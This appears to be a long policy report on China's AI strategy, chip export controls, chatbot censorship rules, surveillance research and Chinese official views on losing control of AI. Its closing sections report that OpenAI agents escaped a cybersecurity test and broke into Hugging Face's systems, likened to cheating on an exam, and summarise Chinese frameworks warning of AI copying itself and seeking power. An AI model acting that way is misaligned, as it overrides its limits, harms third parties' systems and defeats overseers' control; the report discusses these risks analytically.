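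Chinese military writers are often less confident about AI than the Americans who study them. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles whose writers worried about poor military data, networks that an enemy could disrupt, and systems whose reasoning nobody could explain or trust. These problems would hinder the kind of war that PLA doctrine describes, in which AI must work with incomplete data while the enemy tries to deceive it. The PLA has no recent combat data of its own to train AI on and hopes to fill part of the gap with wargames and simulation.

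In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, described Chinese strategists who expected machines to make decisions in battle faster than people could follow. Chinese writers have discussed the danger that a force that keeps people in charge might then lose to one that does not, and the danger that machines might escalate a crisis before any leader has chosen to. It is unclear how much such articles influence the generals who decide what to buy, but the requests for faster targeting suggest that the fear of being too slow is at least as strong as the fear of unintended escalation.

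The Party has its own reasons to be careful. The PLA belongs to the Party, and its official tasks include protecting political security, but Xi has had trouble with its commanders. The US Department of Defense reports that a defence minister was removed in 2023, the head of the PLA's political work was suspended in 2024, and a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, was missing from meetings in early 2025, all apparently because of corruption. New regulations in February 2025 put more emphasis on both combat readiness and political loyalty.

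Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees AI systems that advise commanders as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Such systems can also centralise command by letting Beijing see more and delegate less. A weapon that chose its own targets would weaken central control, because it would take decisions away from the officers and political commissars through whom the Party controls the army. The Party therefore probably has a sincere interest in human control of weapons, at least the most dangerous ones, and its public support for human control of nuclear decisions is consistent with that interest. This is an inference from how the PLA is organised, and no known Party document gives this reason.

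### The dependence on foreign chips

All these plans need compute, and China cannot yet make enough of the best chips. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, so each chip has to calculate quickly and exchange data quickly with the others. The American company Nvidia leads in both, and most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, its software platform. A Chinese chip with the same specifications as Nvidia's would still need software that developers were willing to use.

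The United States has restricted sales since 2022, and it has changed its mind several times about how much to allow.

| Date | American measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for chips above set limits on calculating speed and data exchange, and for advanced chipmaking equipment | Nvidia could no longer freely sell its A100 and H100, and made the A800 and H800, with slower data exchange, for China |
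| October 2023 | New limits that no longer depended on data exchange | The A800 and H800 fell under the controls, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Sales stopped |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, with 15 percent of the revenue for the US government | Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it |
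| December 2025 | Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 to approved customers, for a 25 percent share | Sales became possible again, under conditions |
| November 2026 | Licence required for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Chinese developers may lose access to Nvidia chips abroad |

Before the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company could get round the earlier ones by renting time in a data centre in Malaysia, say, and training its model there on Nvidia chips that never entered China. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that such centres now need a licence. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

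The partial reopening did not restore Nvidia's position. 吳 (2026), in *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*, reported that the company believes the controls have largely shut it out of China's AI data centre market. In the week of the new rule, Nvidia announced that it would stop shipping the chips it could still sell there from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200.

Chips have continued to reach China in other ways. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the Pentagon believes smuggling networks have probably supplied companies including DeepSeek and Huawei, though the restrictions have held back the Chinese industry as a whole. A Reuters investigation that 吳 cites found more than $3 billion worth of Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips.

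The PLA is seeking Nvidia's best chips because Chinese ones still lag behind, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports the finding, which comes from the latest official American assessment, published on November 18, 2026. 吳 writes that in procurement records from 2019 to 2025, military bodies repeatedly asked for A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons and under US sanctions, recently obtained H200s. These records are stronger evidence of how the PLA views domestic chips than speeches about self-reliance, because a military that trusted those chips would have little reason to seek banned ones.

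### China's drive for its own supply

Xi has called for China to become self-sufficient in semiconductors, and the state has spent heavily on this goal. In Shanghai, for example, the contract chipmaker SMIC and the electronics company Huawei were among the largest recipients of local semiconductor funding in 2024. Huawei's Ascend chips and those made by Cambricon are the main domestic alternatives to Nvidia's. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity, but China has a plentiful supply.

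The commission called China's shortage of compute considerable and blamed it mainly on American controls. China still lags in making advanced processors, memory chips and chipmaking machines, and in developing software to rival CUDA. A shortage in any one of these limits what it can do with the others. For example, a new chip factory helps little without the machines or memory it needs.

Some Chinese scholars see an advantage in being cut off from foreign chips. Yang Jianlei, the Beihang University professor who warned against "large-model worship", argues that outside pressure often stimulates innovation and that the blockade could free China from the Western habit of piling up chips and power. The controls have also strengthened the case for self-reliance inside China, since every new restriction shows that foreign supply can stop at any time. Chinese regulators' reaction to the H20 in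 2025 suggests that, to protect demand for Chinese chips, Beijing will sometimes pass up foreign ones that its companies want.

The controls may also matter less for the economic uses of AI than for the most powerful models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) points out that open models take less computing power to deploy. Chinese factories can run them and collect industrial data that competitors lack, so limits on training chips may not stop China from building an advantage in manufacturing.

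### Do the controls make agreement easier or harder?

Washington could use chip controls as bargaining power, because Chinese companies and the PLA both want better chips and Washington can decide how many they get. If it offered more in return for, say, outside testing of powerful models, Beijing would have something to gain by agreeing. But Probasco and colleagues warn that looser controls would help the PLA build the systems it is asking for, which would weaken US security.

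Washington has shown little sign so far of trying such a trade. In 2025 it asked for a share of Nvidia's revenue. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before the two leaders met in November 2026, US officials said Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia and the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement. Washington's bargaining power also shrinks as Chinese chips improve, and it is weaker if Beijing regards any American supply as temporary.

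The opposing argument is that the export controls persuade Beijing that talk of restraint is a way to hold China back. The US Department of Defense reports that Beijing believes both American parties favour containing China, and that Beijing has condemned the controls and other measures as attempts to suppress its development. The remote-access rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day of the Shenzhen summit. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new curbs among the things that could test the improvement in relations.

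Beijing would have reason to be suspicious even if the American negotiators were sincere. China has less compute and weaker models, so a freeze at today's levels would preserve the American lead. If Washington proposed a limit on training while also restricting China's access to the chips needed for it, a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that both measures were meant to preserve that lead.

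The controls have not stopped the two governments from talking, however. Beijing kept seeking working-level contacts in 2024, although the PLA refused several high-level ones, and it agreed to a dialogue on AI in 2026 after more than three years of chip restrictions. The controls therefore seem a bigger obstacle to agreements limiting how capable Chinese AI can become than to agreements about accidents or misuse. Nobody knows how Beijing would respond to an explicit offer of chips in exchange for safety measures, because Washington doesn't appear to have made one.

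### Is China racing to superhuman AI?

American politicians often say the United States and China are in an AI race. This can mean simply that China wants to lead the world in AI, or that it is trying to be first to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, because it believes the winner would gain lasting dominance. If Beijing believed that, it would be very hard to persuade it to slow down.

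There is plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI. ODNI told the Senate that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, the State Council's 2017 target date for becoming the main centre of AI innovation. Xi's 2025 call to "win superiority" is further evidence. According to *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026), a House committee concluded that Beijing wants to control "the full AI stack", from chips to applications, to strengthen its military and withstand foreign pressure. But a country could want all of this without expecting superintelligence, just as countries have wanted to lead in steel or aviation.

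The best evidence of a race to superhuman AI comes from companies. At Alibaba's annual conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu said artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, was only a starting point and the final goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also described AGI as his company's aim. These ambitions may well be genuine, but Wu was also speaking to customers and investors, and neither man sets state policy. Other Chinese developers have been less hopeful. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's work on Qwen, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent. He said serving existing customers used up most of his team's compute.

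China's spending on AI does not look like a race either. In February 2025 Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud computing and AI, a very large sum in China. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each invested more than that in 2025 alone, mostly in data centres. But the comparison is flawed because Chinese companies cannot freely buy the chips they would spend the money on, and outsiders cannot see what the state spends in secret.

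Official texts are mostly about putting AI to use. AI Plus sets targets for adoption but none for reaching AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo did call for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and in the same sentence to the risks. Yang goes further in his essay for the Party press, writing that people really want a technical system that extends human abilities, not an independent "mind". That is only his own view, but it would be odd for a Party journal to print it if the leadership were preparing the country for a race to superintelligence.

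In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they think that American companies with an interest in lighter regulation have promoted much of the talk of a race. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which is inconsistent with racing. They acknowledge that their argument rests on what China does in public. Parts of it are now weaker because Beijing is guarding AI more closely than before, as shown by the reported travel limits on DeepSeek staff, the Manus decision and the draft export rules of October 2026.

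Even so, Beijing still lets companies publish their best models, which a government would hardly do if it thought a small lead could decide who dominates the world. Together with the adoption targets and the dispersed spending, this makes China more likely to be competing for economic and military strength than running a crash programme for superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing. An early sign would be a halt to open releases of the strongest models, which the draft export rules would let officials order through licensing.

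## Why might AI threaten Communist Party rule, and how does the Party respond?

On September 13, 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the CAC's journal, *China Cyberspace*. Its title, in David Cowhig's English translation (2026), begins "Comprehensively Build a Strong Security Barrier for Artificial Intelligence". Chen first repeats Xi's instructions that China should treat AI as a strategic industry, with innovation as the driving force and security as the minimum requirement. He then lists six risks, which the financial site JRJ reprinted in Chinese:

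1. "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives can use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk.
2. AI makes it easier to find software flaws and attack computer networks, which endangers China's critical infrastructure.
3. Foreign spies can use AI to gather data, and Chinese users leak it by typing sensitive information into foreign AI products. Open-source agents, such as the "lobster" tools popular in early 2026, can let outsiders take control of a device.
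4. Countries that lead in AI hold others back through export controls, industry standards and closed models.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, misuse of personal information and unclear legal responsibility disrupt the way society is governed.
6. AI is changing warfare, as Chen thinks the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran has shown.

Chen writes that the rumours and propaganda in the first item directly threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security. He links the danger to the rapid adoption of AI, which had more than 500 million Chinese users by June 2026. He blames enemies who misuse AI, and does not discuss citizens with grievances of their own or Chinese chatbots that give the wrong answer without any enemy's help.

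The Ministry of State Security (MSS) often blames discontent on foreign forces. China Leadership Monitor, an American journal on Chinese politics, notes that the ministry watches dissidents and religious and ethnic minorities at home, perhaps because China's leaders are convinced that foreigners back them. In July 2025 the ministry accused "certain Western countries" of using masses of online accounts to stir up quarrels over gender and labour disputes, according to Global Times (2025). Lingua Sinica's *Turtles for the Traitors* summarises a China Digital Times analysis of three years of the ministry's posts, which found that the ministry had stretched the idea of hostile foreign forces to cover the most routine activities of daily life.

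Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, in his discussion of cyberattacks. He presents them as signs that hacking has entered a new stage, in which machines find flaws on an industrial scale and AI fights AI. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, points out that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Naming them probably also supported his complaint about technological monopoly, since both companies keep their models closed and do not offer them in China.

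Chen does not list job losses among the six risks. He also does not discuss China's own hacking, although Anthropic had reported only days earlier that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find unknown flaws in a major security product. Nor does he mention human extinction, as a column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), observes. Some in the government do acknowledge such dangers. On September 1 a CAC official had included extreme loss of control among five risks from AI, as 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports.

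Chen asks for a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments and specific laws on AI, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also wants more research on chips and software. Several of these measures would give his ministry more work and influence, but he has raised the same fears for years. Liu's *From AI to to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure* describes an earlier article in the same journal in which he warned of AI-driven "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to change how a population thinks. In April 2026 he listed six threats to the country in an article in *Qiushi* and put foreign-backed subversion first, according to Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). The essay is therefore good evidence of a settled view in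 the security services.

### How AI could weaken the Party

Generative AI makes political persuasion less labor-intensive, so foreigners who want to influence Chinese opinion now need far fewer people who can write natural Chinese. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025), two Chinese scholars of international relations, argue that such tools let states produce propaganda quickly, adapt it as it spreads and do lasting damage to the information people rely on. Experiments in Britain support part of this argument. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. The models could change people's opinions, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

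China also has some reason to suspect foreign governments. Reuters reported in 2024 that in his first term Trump had authorised the CIA to use fake online identities to spread negative stories about Xi's government. But we lack evidence that a foreign campaign using AI has changed political opinion inside China. The danger is plausible, and the MSS has an interest in making it look large.

Chatbots can also embarrass the Party without outside interference. In 2017 Tencent removed two chatbots from its QQ messaging service after one answered "no" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party, and the other said its "China dream" was to go to America. In February 2023 a Chinese chatbot called ChatYuan went offline within days of its launch, after users shared answers that were gloomy about China's economy and called Russia's war in Ukraine an invasion. These cases don't show that the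 answers changed anyone's political views.

The best evidence on that point comes from an experiment with an older technology. Chen Yuyu and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software for getting round the internet blocks (*The Impact of Media Censorship*, 2019). Nearly half did not use it, and almost none of those who did spent time on foreign news sites. When students were also given quizzes that rewarded them for reading foreign news, many kept reading after the rewards stopped. These students learned more, trusted the government less and grew more pessimistic about the economy.

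An uncensored chatbot might have a similar effect, because a student asking for help with a history essay could get forbidden information without looking for it. This inference is based on one group of elite students, but it helps explain why the Party doesn't rely on people's lack of interest in such information.

Foreign models are harder for Chinese officials to supervise. The major American services don't operate in mainland China, but people reach them through resellers or software that bypasses the blocks. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the MSS warned about "AI relay stations", intermediaries that offer access to many models in one place. The warning is good evidence that such access exists and worries the ministry, but it doesn't show how many people use it or what they ask. Chen's complaint about foreign products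 is more about leaked data than forbidden ideas.

Private companies pose another problem, because they decide what hundreds of millions of people see. Newspaper editors in China answer to Party propaganda departments, but a recommendation algorithm selects posts according to what keeps users watching. Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan, of the China University of Mining and Technology, argue that AI helps the state govern but can also distance some users from the official ideology and weaken their attachment to the political system. They identify a failure of gatekeeping as one cause of political risk and propose putting people back in charge of checking what algorithms recommend.

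The Party acted on this fear before chatbots were common. In 2018 regulators ordered ByteDance to close a popular joke-sharing app. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly for a product out of step with "core socialist values" and promised to expand his team of content checkers from 6,000 to 10,000. The episode strongly suggests that officials worried about a private company's influence on its audience, though it does little to show that the jokes endangered the Party.

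### What a chatbot must pass before launch

The Party's main answer to these problems is to check models before the public can use them. The CAC and six other agencies set providers' basic duties in their 2023 rules on generative AI, which are softer than the first draft. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or a company's internal use of a model. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve ideals that includes prosperity, democracy, equality and patriotism. The important part for chatbots is a list of banned output, above all calls to overthrow the socialist system or split the country, and content that damages China's image.

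A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), turns these duties into tests. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and grew out of a February 2024 technical document that listed 31 risks. Eight of those risks fall under core socialist values and nine under discrimination. The rest cover unfair business practices, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

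Under the 2024 document, a developer first screens its training data and must reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. It then builds a list of forbidden keywords covering the 17 risks of political content and discrimination, and updates the list weekly. A separate draft standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, defines safety to include censoring criticism of Party rule, according to CSET, which translated it.

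The question tests come next. The numbers for refusals below are from Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance consultancy, and refer to the current standard. The numbers for the main test are from the 2024 document.

| Test | Minimum number of questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95 percent refused in a sample of 300 |
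| Legitimate questions the model should answer | 500 | At most 5 percent refused in a sample of 300 |

Under the 2024 document, the legitimate questions had to include ones about China's political system, history and heroes. Otherwise, a developer could pass easily by making its chatbot refuse anything that sounds political. The Party wants chatbots to discuss these subjects in an approved way, so that students and other users do not have to look elsewhere.

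The company, or a firm it hires, writes up the results in a security assessment. The company then sends the assessment, its keyword list and its test questions to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there test the model themselves before the CAC in Beijing reviews the application. If the CAC approves, the service gets a registration number and a place on a public list, which had 346 entries by the end of March 2025. The same process covers political content and other harms, so a foreign inspector who asked to see how China tests its chatbots for safety would also see its censorship rules.

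After registration, the company must keep filtering what users type and what the model produces, and report illegal content to the authorities. The CAC said that in the first stage of a 2025 campaign it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules and removed some 960,000 pieces of harmful content. The penalties have also grown. Since January 2026, the revised Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for network operators whose failure to meet their security duties does especially serious harm (Zou Xuegeng, 2026).

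These requirements are stronger evidence of motive than Chen's essay. Companies must devote staff and time to meeting them and make their products somewhat less useful, while Beijing wants those same companies to catch up with American rivals. The leaders would be unlikely to accept these drawbacks if they thought the danger was imaginary.

### An experiment on Chinese models

The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu measured the results in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, taking their topics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. They put the questions to four Chinese and five American models in both Chinese and English, and repeated the test many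 times because a model's answers to the same question can vary.

DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent of the questions, and Ernie Bot, from the search company Baidu, refused 32 percent. The models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies were shorter and had more errors. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, as a Japanese scientist. Unlike a refusal, a false answer may never alert the user that the subject is sensitive.

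Pan and Xu infer that deliberate adjustment by developers contributes more to the gap than the training data does. Chinese models are trained partly on a censored internet, which may contain less about forbidden subjects. But their answers were also more censored than the American models' when the researchers asked in English, where uncensored material is plentiful. The experiment can't fully separate the two causes, because outsiders don't know what data the companies used.

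The study has other limits. The researchers picked questions likely to trigger censorship, so the refusal rates are a poor guide to everyday use. They tested models that companies have since replaced. They also measured what the models produced, not what readers believed afterward. Still, the difference between 36 percent and less than 3 percent is too large to be explained by the wording of the questions, and it fits the rules Chinese developers must follow.

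### How AI strengthens the Party

The Party also uses AI as a tool of control. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that AI systems now support censorship in the public and private domains. Older filters looked for forbidden words, so users got round them with puns and coded phrases. A language model can recognise a complaint that contains no forbidden words. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked data set with 133,000 examples of content for training such a system. The examples included complaints about corrupt police officers and rural poverty, and an old saying about the loss of power that might be applied to the Party. It is unclear who built the system or whether anyone used it widely.

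Surveillance is most extensive in Xinjiang, the western region where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch (2019), in *China's Algorithms of Repression*, reverse-engineered a mobile app that police there used to collect information and receive orders. It was linked to a central system that gathered data from checkpoints, cameras and officials' visits to homes. The system flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door, and police then investigated them. Much of this was simple data matching rather than advanced AI, and it depended on large numbers of officials to enter data and visit homes.

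*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, is the most careful attempt to measure whether AI helps the Party keep control. It examines whether face recognition helps the Chinese state suppress protest, and whether the state's demand for it helps the companies that make it. The economists combined records of nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with data on 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. The unrest data came from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports.

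The economists found that police bought more face recognition, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it, in the three months after unrest in their area. It was harder to show that these purchases reduced later unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make the cameras look useless or even harmful.

To get round this, the economists used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which officials do not control. They compared how much unrest the same favourable weather produced in places with different amounts of face recognition. That weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more of the technology, even after the economists allowed for other differences between places, such as wealth.

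Companies that won face recognition contracts also benefited, producing about 49 percent more software products over the next two years than before. Some of the new software was for commercial customers, and the companies also became more likely to export. A likely reason is that police contracts give a company access to huge numbers of images, which can also improve its commercial products. The economists found no measurable harm to firms without contracts. In face recognition, the Party's goals of control and growth supported each other.

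The effect on protest is less certain than the effect on companies. The economists acknowledged that they could not estimate it directly. GDELT only includes events that reach the news, so if police with better cameras also became better at keeping protests out of the news, the data would show a decline that had not happened. Places that bought face recognition may also have improved their policing in other ways at the same time. The study covers face recognition in a period that ended before ChatGPT, so it does not show whether chatbots help or harm the Party.

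Surveillance did not prevent the protests of November 2022, when people in many cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, demonstrated against the government's strict COVID-19 controls and some called for Xi to resign. Afterwards police traced and questioned participants, reportedly with the help of phone location data and face recognition. The demonstrations faded partly because of this and partly because the government dropped most of the controls within weeks.

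### Does control leave the leaders uninformed?

Dictatorships have trouble finding out what people think because people are afraid to speak openly. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022) argues that AI can make this problem worse. Leaders may trust an AI system because it appears objective, even though censorship and fear distorted the data it learned from. They may then act on advice that confirms what they wanted to believe. So even if AI helps the Party catch its critics, it could make the Party worse at noticing its own mistakes.

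Evidence suggests that the distortion is large. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) asked Chinese citizens in two ways whether they supported the Party. More than 90 percent expressed support when asked directly. When people reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that nobody could tell which ones, support fell to between 50 and 70 percent. An AI system that learned from what people say openly would learn the higher figure.

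In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang found that AI for detecting political dissent performed worse where repression was stronger, because people hid the views it was supposed to recognise out of fear. Filters can also mistakenly block content that supports the Party. On July 2, 2026, a Tencent platform apparently blocked a Communist Youth League video about the Party's 105th anniversary for "suspected violation of national policies", according to HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026).

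But the Party has long known about this problem and has left some channels open for criticism. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) studied millions of social media posts and found that censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that might lead to collective action. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu (2017) analysed 13.2 billion posts from Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and found that they could help predict protests and reveal corrupt local officials. The Party can therefore learn a good deal from complaints as long as it lets people make them. Both studies use data from before Xi's tightest restrictions, and less criticism probably survives today.

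Chatbots might even give the Party a new source of honest information. People ask them about debts, illnesses and trouble at work, often more frankly than they would in public posts, and the companies that run them must cooperate with the authorities. There is no public evidence that officials use chat records to track public opinion on a large scale. If users learned that officials were doing this, they would probably censor themselves with chatbots too.

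### Has AI helped or endangered the Party so far?

On present evidence, AI has helped the Party more than it has endangered it. *AI-tocracy* gives reasonable, though indirect, evidence that face recognition reduced unrest, and the censorship experiment shows that the state can get private developers to build its limits into their products. The evidence of danger consists of a few embarrassing chatbot answers and a foreign threat that the MSS describes but hardly documents. More than 500 million people have used AI by Chen's own count, and no protest movement is known to have grown out of it.

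The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the benefits come mostly from an older kind of AI. Police have used face recognition for more than a decade, long enough for economists to measure its effects. Generative AI has been in wide use for about three years, under strict controls from early on, so the lack of visible harm may mean that the danger was small or that the controls worked. The harm from bad information would also be hard to see until it led the leaders to make a serious mistake.

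The controls depend on companies that the state can regulate, so they are weakened by open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. A user who runs such a model at home does not have to register, and no company filters the answers or records the questions. Probably few Chinese citizens do this today, but it will become easier as capable models become small enough to run on ordinary computers.

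## Do China's leaders fear losing control of AI itself?

Of the four motives, the wish to keep AI itself under control has the fewest binding rules behind it and far less money than the drive for growth. Most of the evidence for it therefore comes from statements, including some by Xi. Officials and their advisers have described the danger in more detail since 2024.

### What Xi has told officials

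At the April 2025 study session, Xi called for monitoring, warning and emergency systems. These would help against a model that escaped its developers, but just as much against hackers or a faulty traffic-control program. He sounded more worried in a January 2026 address to officials from across the country. According to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a reprint of a New York Times report, he ranked AI with the steam engine and electricity and warned that China must not let it "spiral out of control". He wanted officials to anticipate problems and act early.

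The January warning is better evidence than a speech to foreigners, because Xi was talking to the people who would have to carry out his instructions. It is unclear, though, whether he meant losing control of AI itself or social harms such as lost jobs and online rumours. The reporters connected the remark with social stability and the Party's hold on power. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. That is more clearly about AI itself, but the phrase has been official language since 2023, and Xi is not known to have spoken publicly about human extinction.

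### The emergency plan and the Governance Framework

In February 2025 the Party leadership and the State Council issued a revised National Emergency Response Plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The plan is a high-ranking document, and under Chinese law emergency work includes prevention and monitoring as well as response. But *anquan* is ambiguous here too, so an "incident" could be a cyberattack, an industrial accident or a model that nobody can switch off. The plan shows that senior officials think AI could do harm on a national scale, but it is weak evidence that they expect the AI's own behaviour to cause that harm.

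The technical experts who work under the CAC have been much more specific. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, compares the two editions of their AI Safety Governance Framework. In the first, from September 2024, the experts wrote that they could not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and so compete with humans for control. In the second, a year later, they wrote that this might start with a sudden leap in intelligence larger than anyone had expected, and they made "preventing loss of control" one of their principles. The CAC later posted on its website an expert's commentary explaining that the principle was meant to guard against dangers to human survival.

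The second edition also warns that models learn a good deal about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from their training data, and that extremists could extract this knowledge. It calls this a loss of control as well, but here the state loses control of dangerous knowledge while the AI does what its user asks. The distinction matters when Chinese officials say they worry about "loss of control", because a government could care a great deal about terrorists using chatbots and very little about AI with goals of its own. The framework clearly addresses both risks, but its drafters are advisers and no company has to follow it.

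### How much has become a rule?

Very little of this has reached binding law. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks, but it doesn't require developers to pass a loss-of-control test. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed for an article in The Star, compared what OpenAI and Alibaba must do before they release a model. He said California's law makes companies plan for an AI system that exceeds human control or causes a large number of deaths, while Chinese rules concentrate on information and data.

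The CAC's tests support his view. Chatbots must pass tests for 31 risks, none of which involves an AI acting against its operators. The 2024 document that introduced those tests includes a request that developers be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves, but it gives no way to check for either ability.

China came closest to a rule on this in May 2026, when the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at noticing when an agent misbehaves, stepping in, blocking it and repairing the damage, and users should keep the final say over the agent's decisions. The Straits Times reports that the agencies listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software flaws. Given the other risks listed, the phrase probably refers mostly to ordinary failures,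 such as an agent deleting a customer's files. But a more dangerous agent would call for much the same remedies, so a company that builds them for ordinary failures will already have them.

Stricter rules may follow. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, said at a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. On December 1 the *People's Daily* printed an article by Zhang Hongshi, the head of a provincial academy of social sciences, who proposed requiring approval for high-risk systems before they enter the market. Zhang also called for continuous monitoring, auditable records and people ready to take over when a system fails. He mentioned loss of control only in passing, in a list of risks that also included made-up answers and deepfakes.

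### Two warnings in the Party's theory press

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On July 24 *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary on the break-in, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Should Take the Blame for AI That May Get Out of Control?", 2026). Zhong began by saying that something people had long worried about had finally happened. He compared the agents to a student who climbs out of the exam room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers.

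Zhong explained the danger in terms familiar to Western safety researchers. He retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which, without any malice, uses up the Earth to make them. He argued that a capable system with one goal and enough tools can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route its designers never imagined, so checking that each step looks safe isn't enough. He cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sided with the growing number of people who regard the risk as real.

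He thought the break-in happened because the United States pays too little attention to safety, and that the European Union regulates so strictly that it holds back innovation. He wanted leading companies to be cautious and add guardrails to their models, but he firmly rejected giving up AI development. The commentary appeared on the journal's website rather than in the journal itself, so it is a weaker signal of Party policy than its subject might suggest.

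The second piece, Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), did appear in *Qiushi*. It ran in a column called "Focus on AI" in issue 22, published on November 16, 2026, and covers the practical obstacles to governing AI worldwide. Qing Yuan is probably a pen name. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. In English, the term usually means a very fast rise in ability that begins once AI systems can improve AI systems.

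According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Table.Media's *National security* (2026) says that articles in *Qiushi* are generally treated as political guidelines for the Party. The LessWrong post also reports a more cautious view, that the article gives the journal's own opinion and announces no change of policy.

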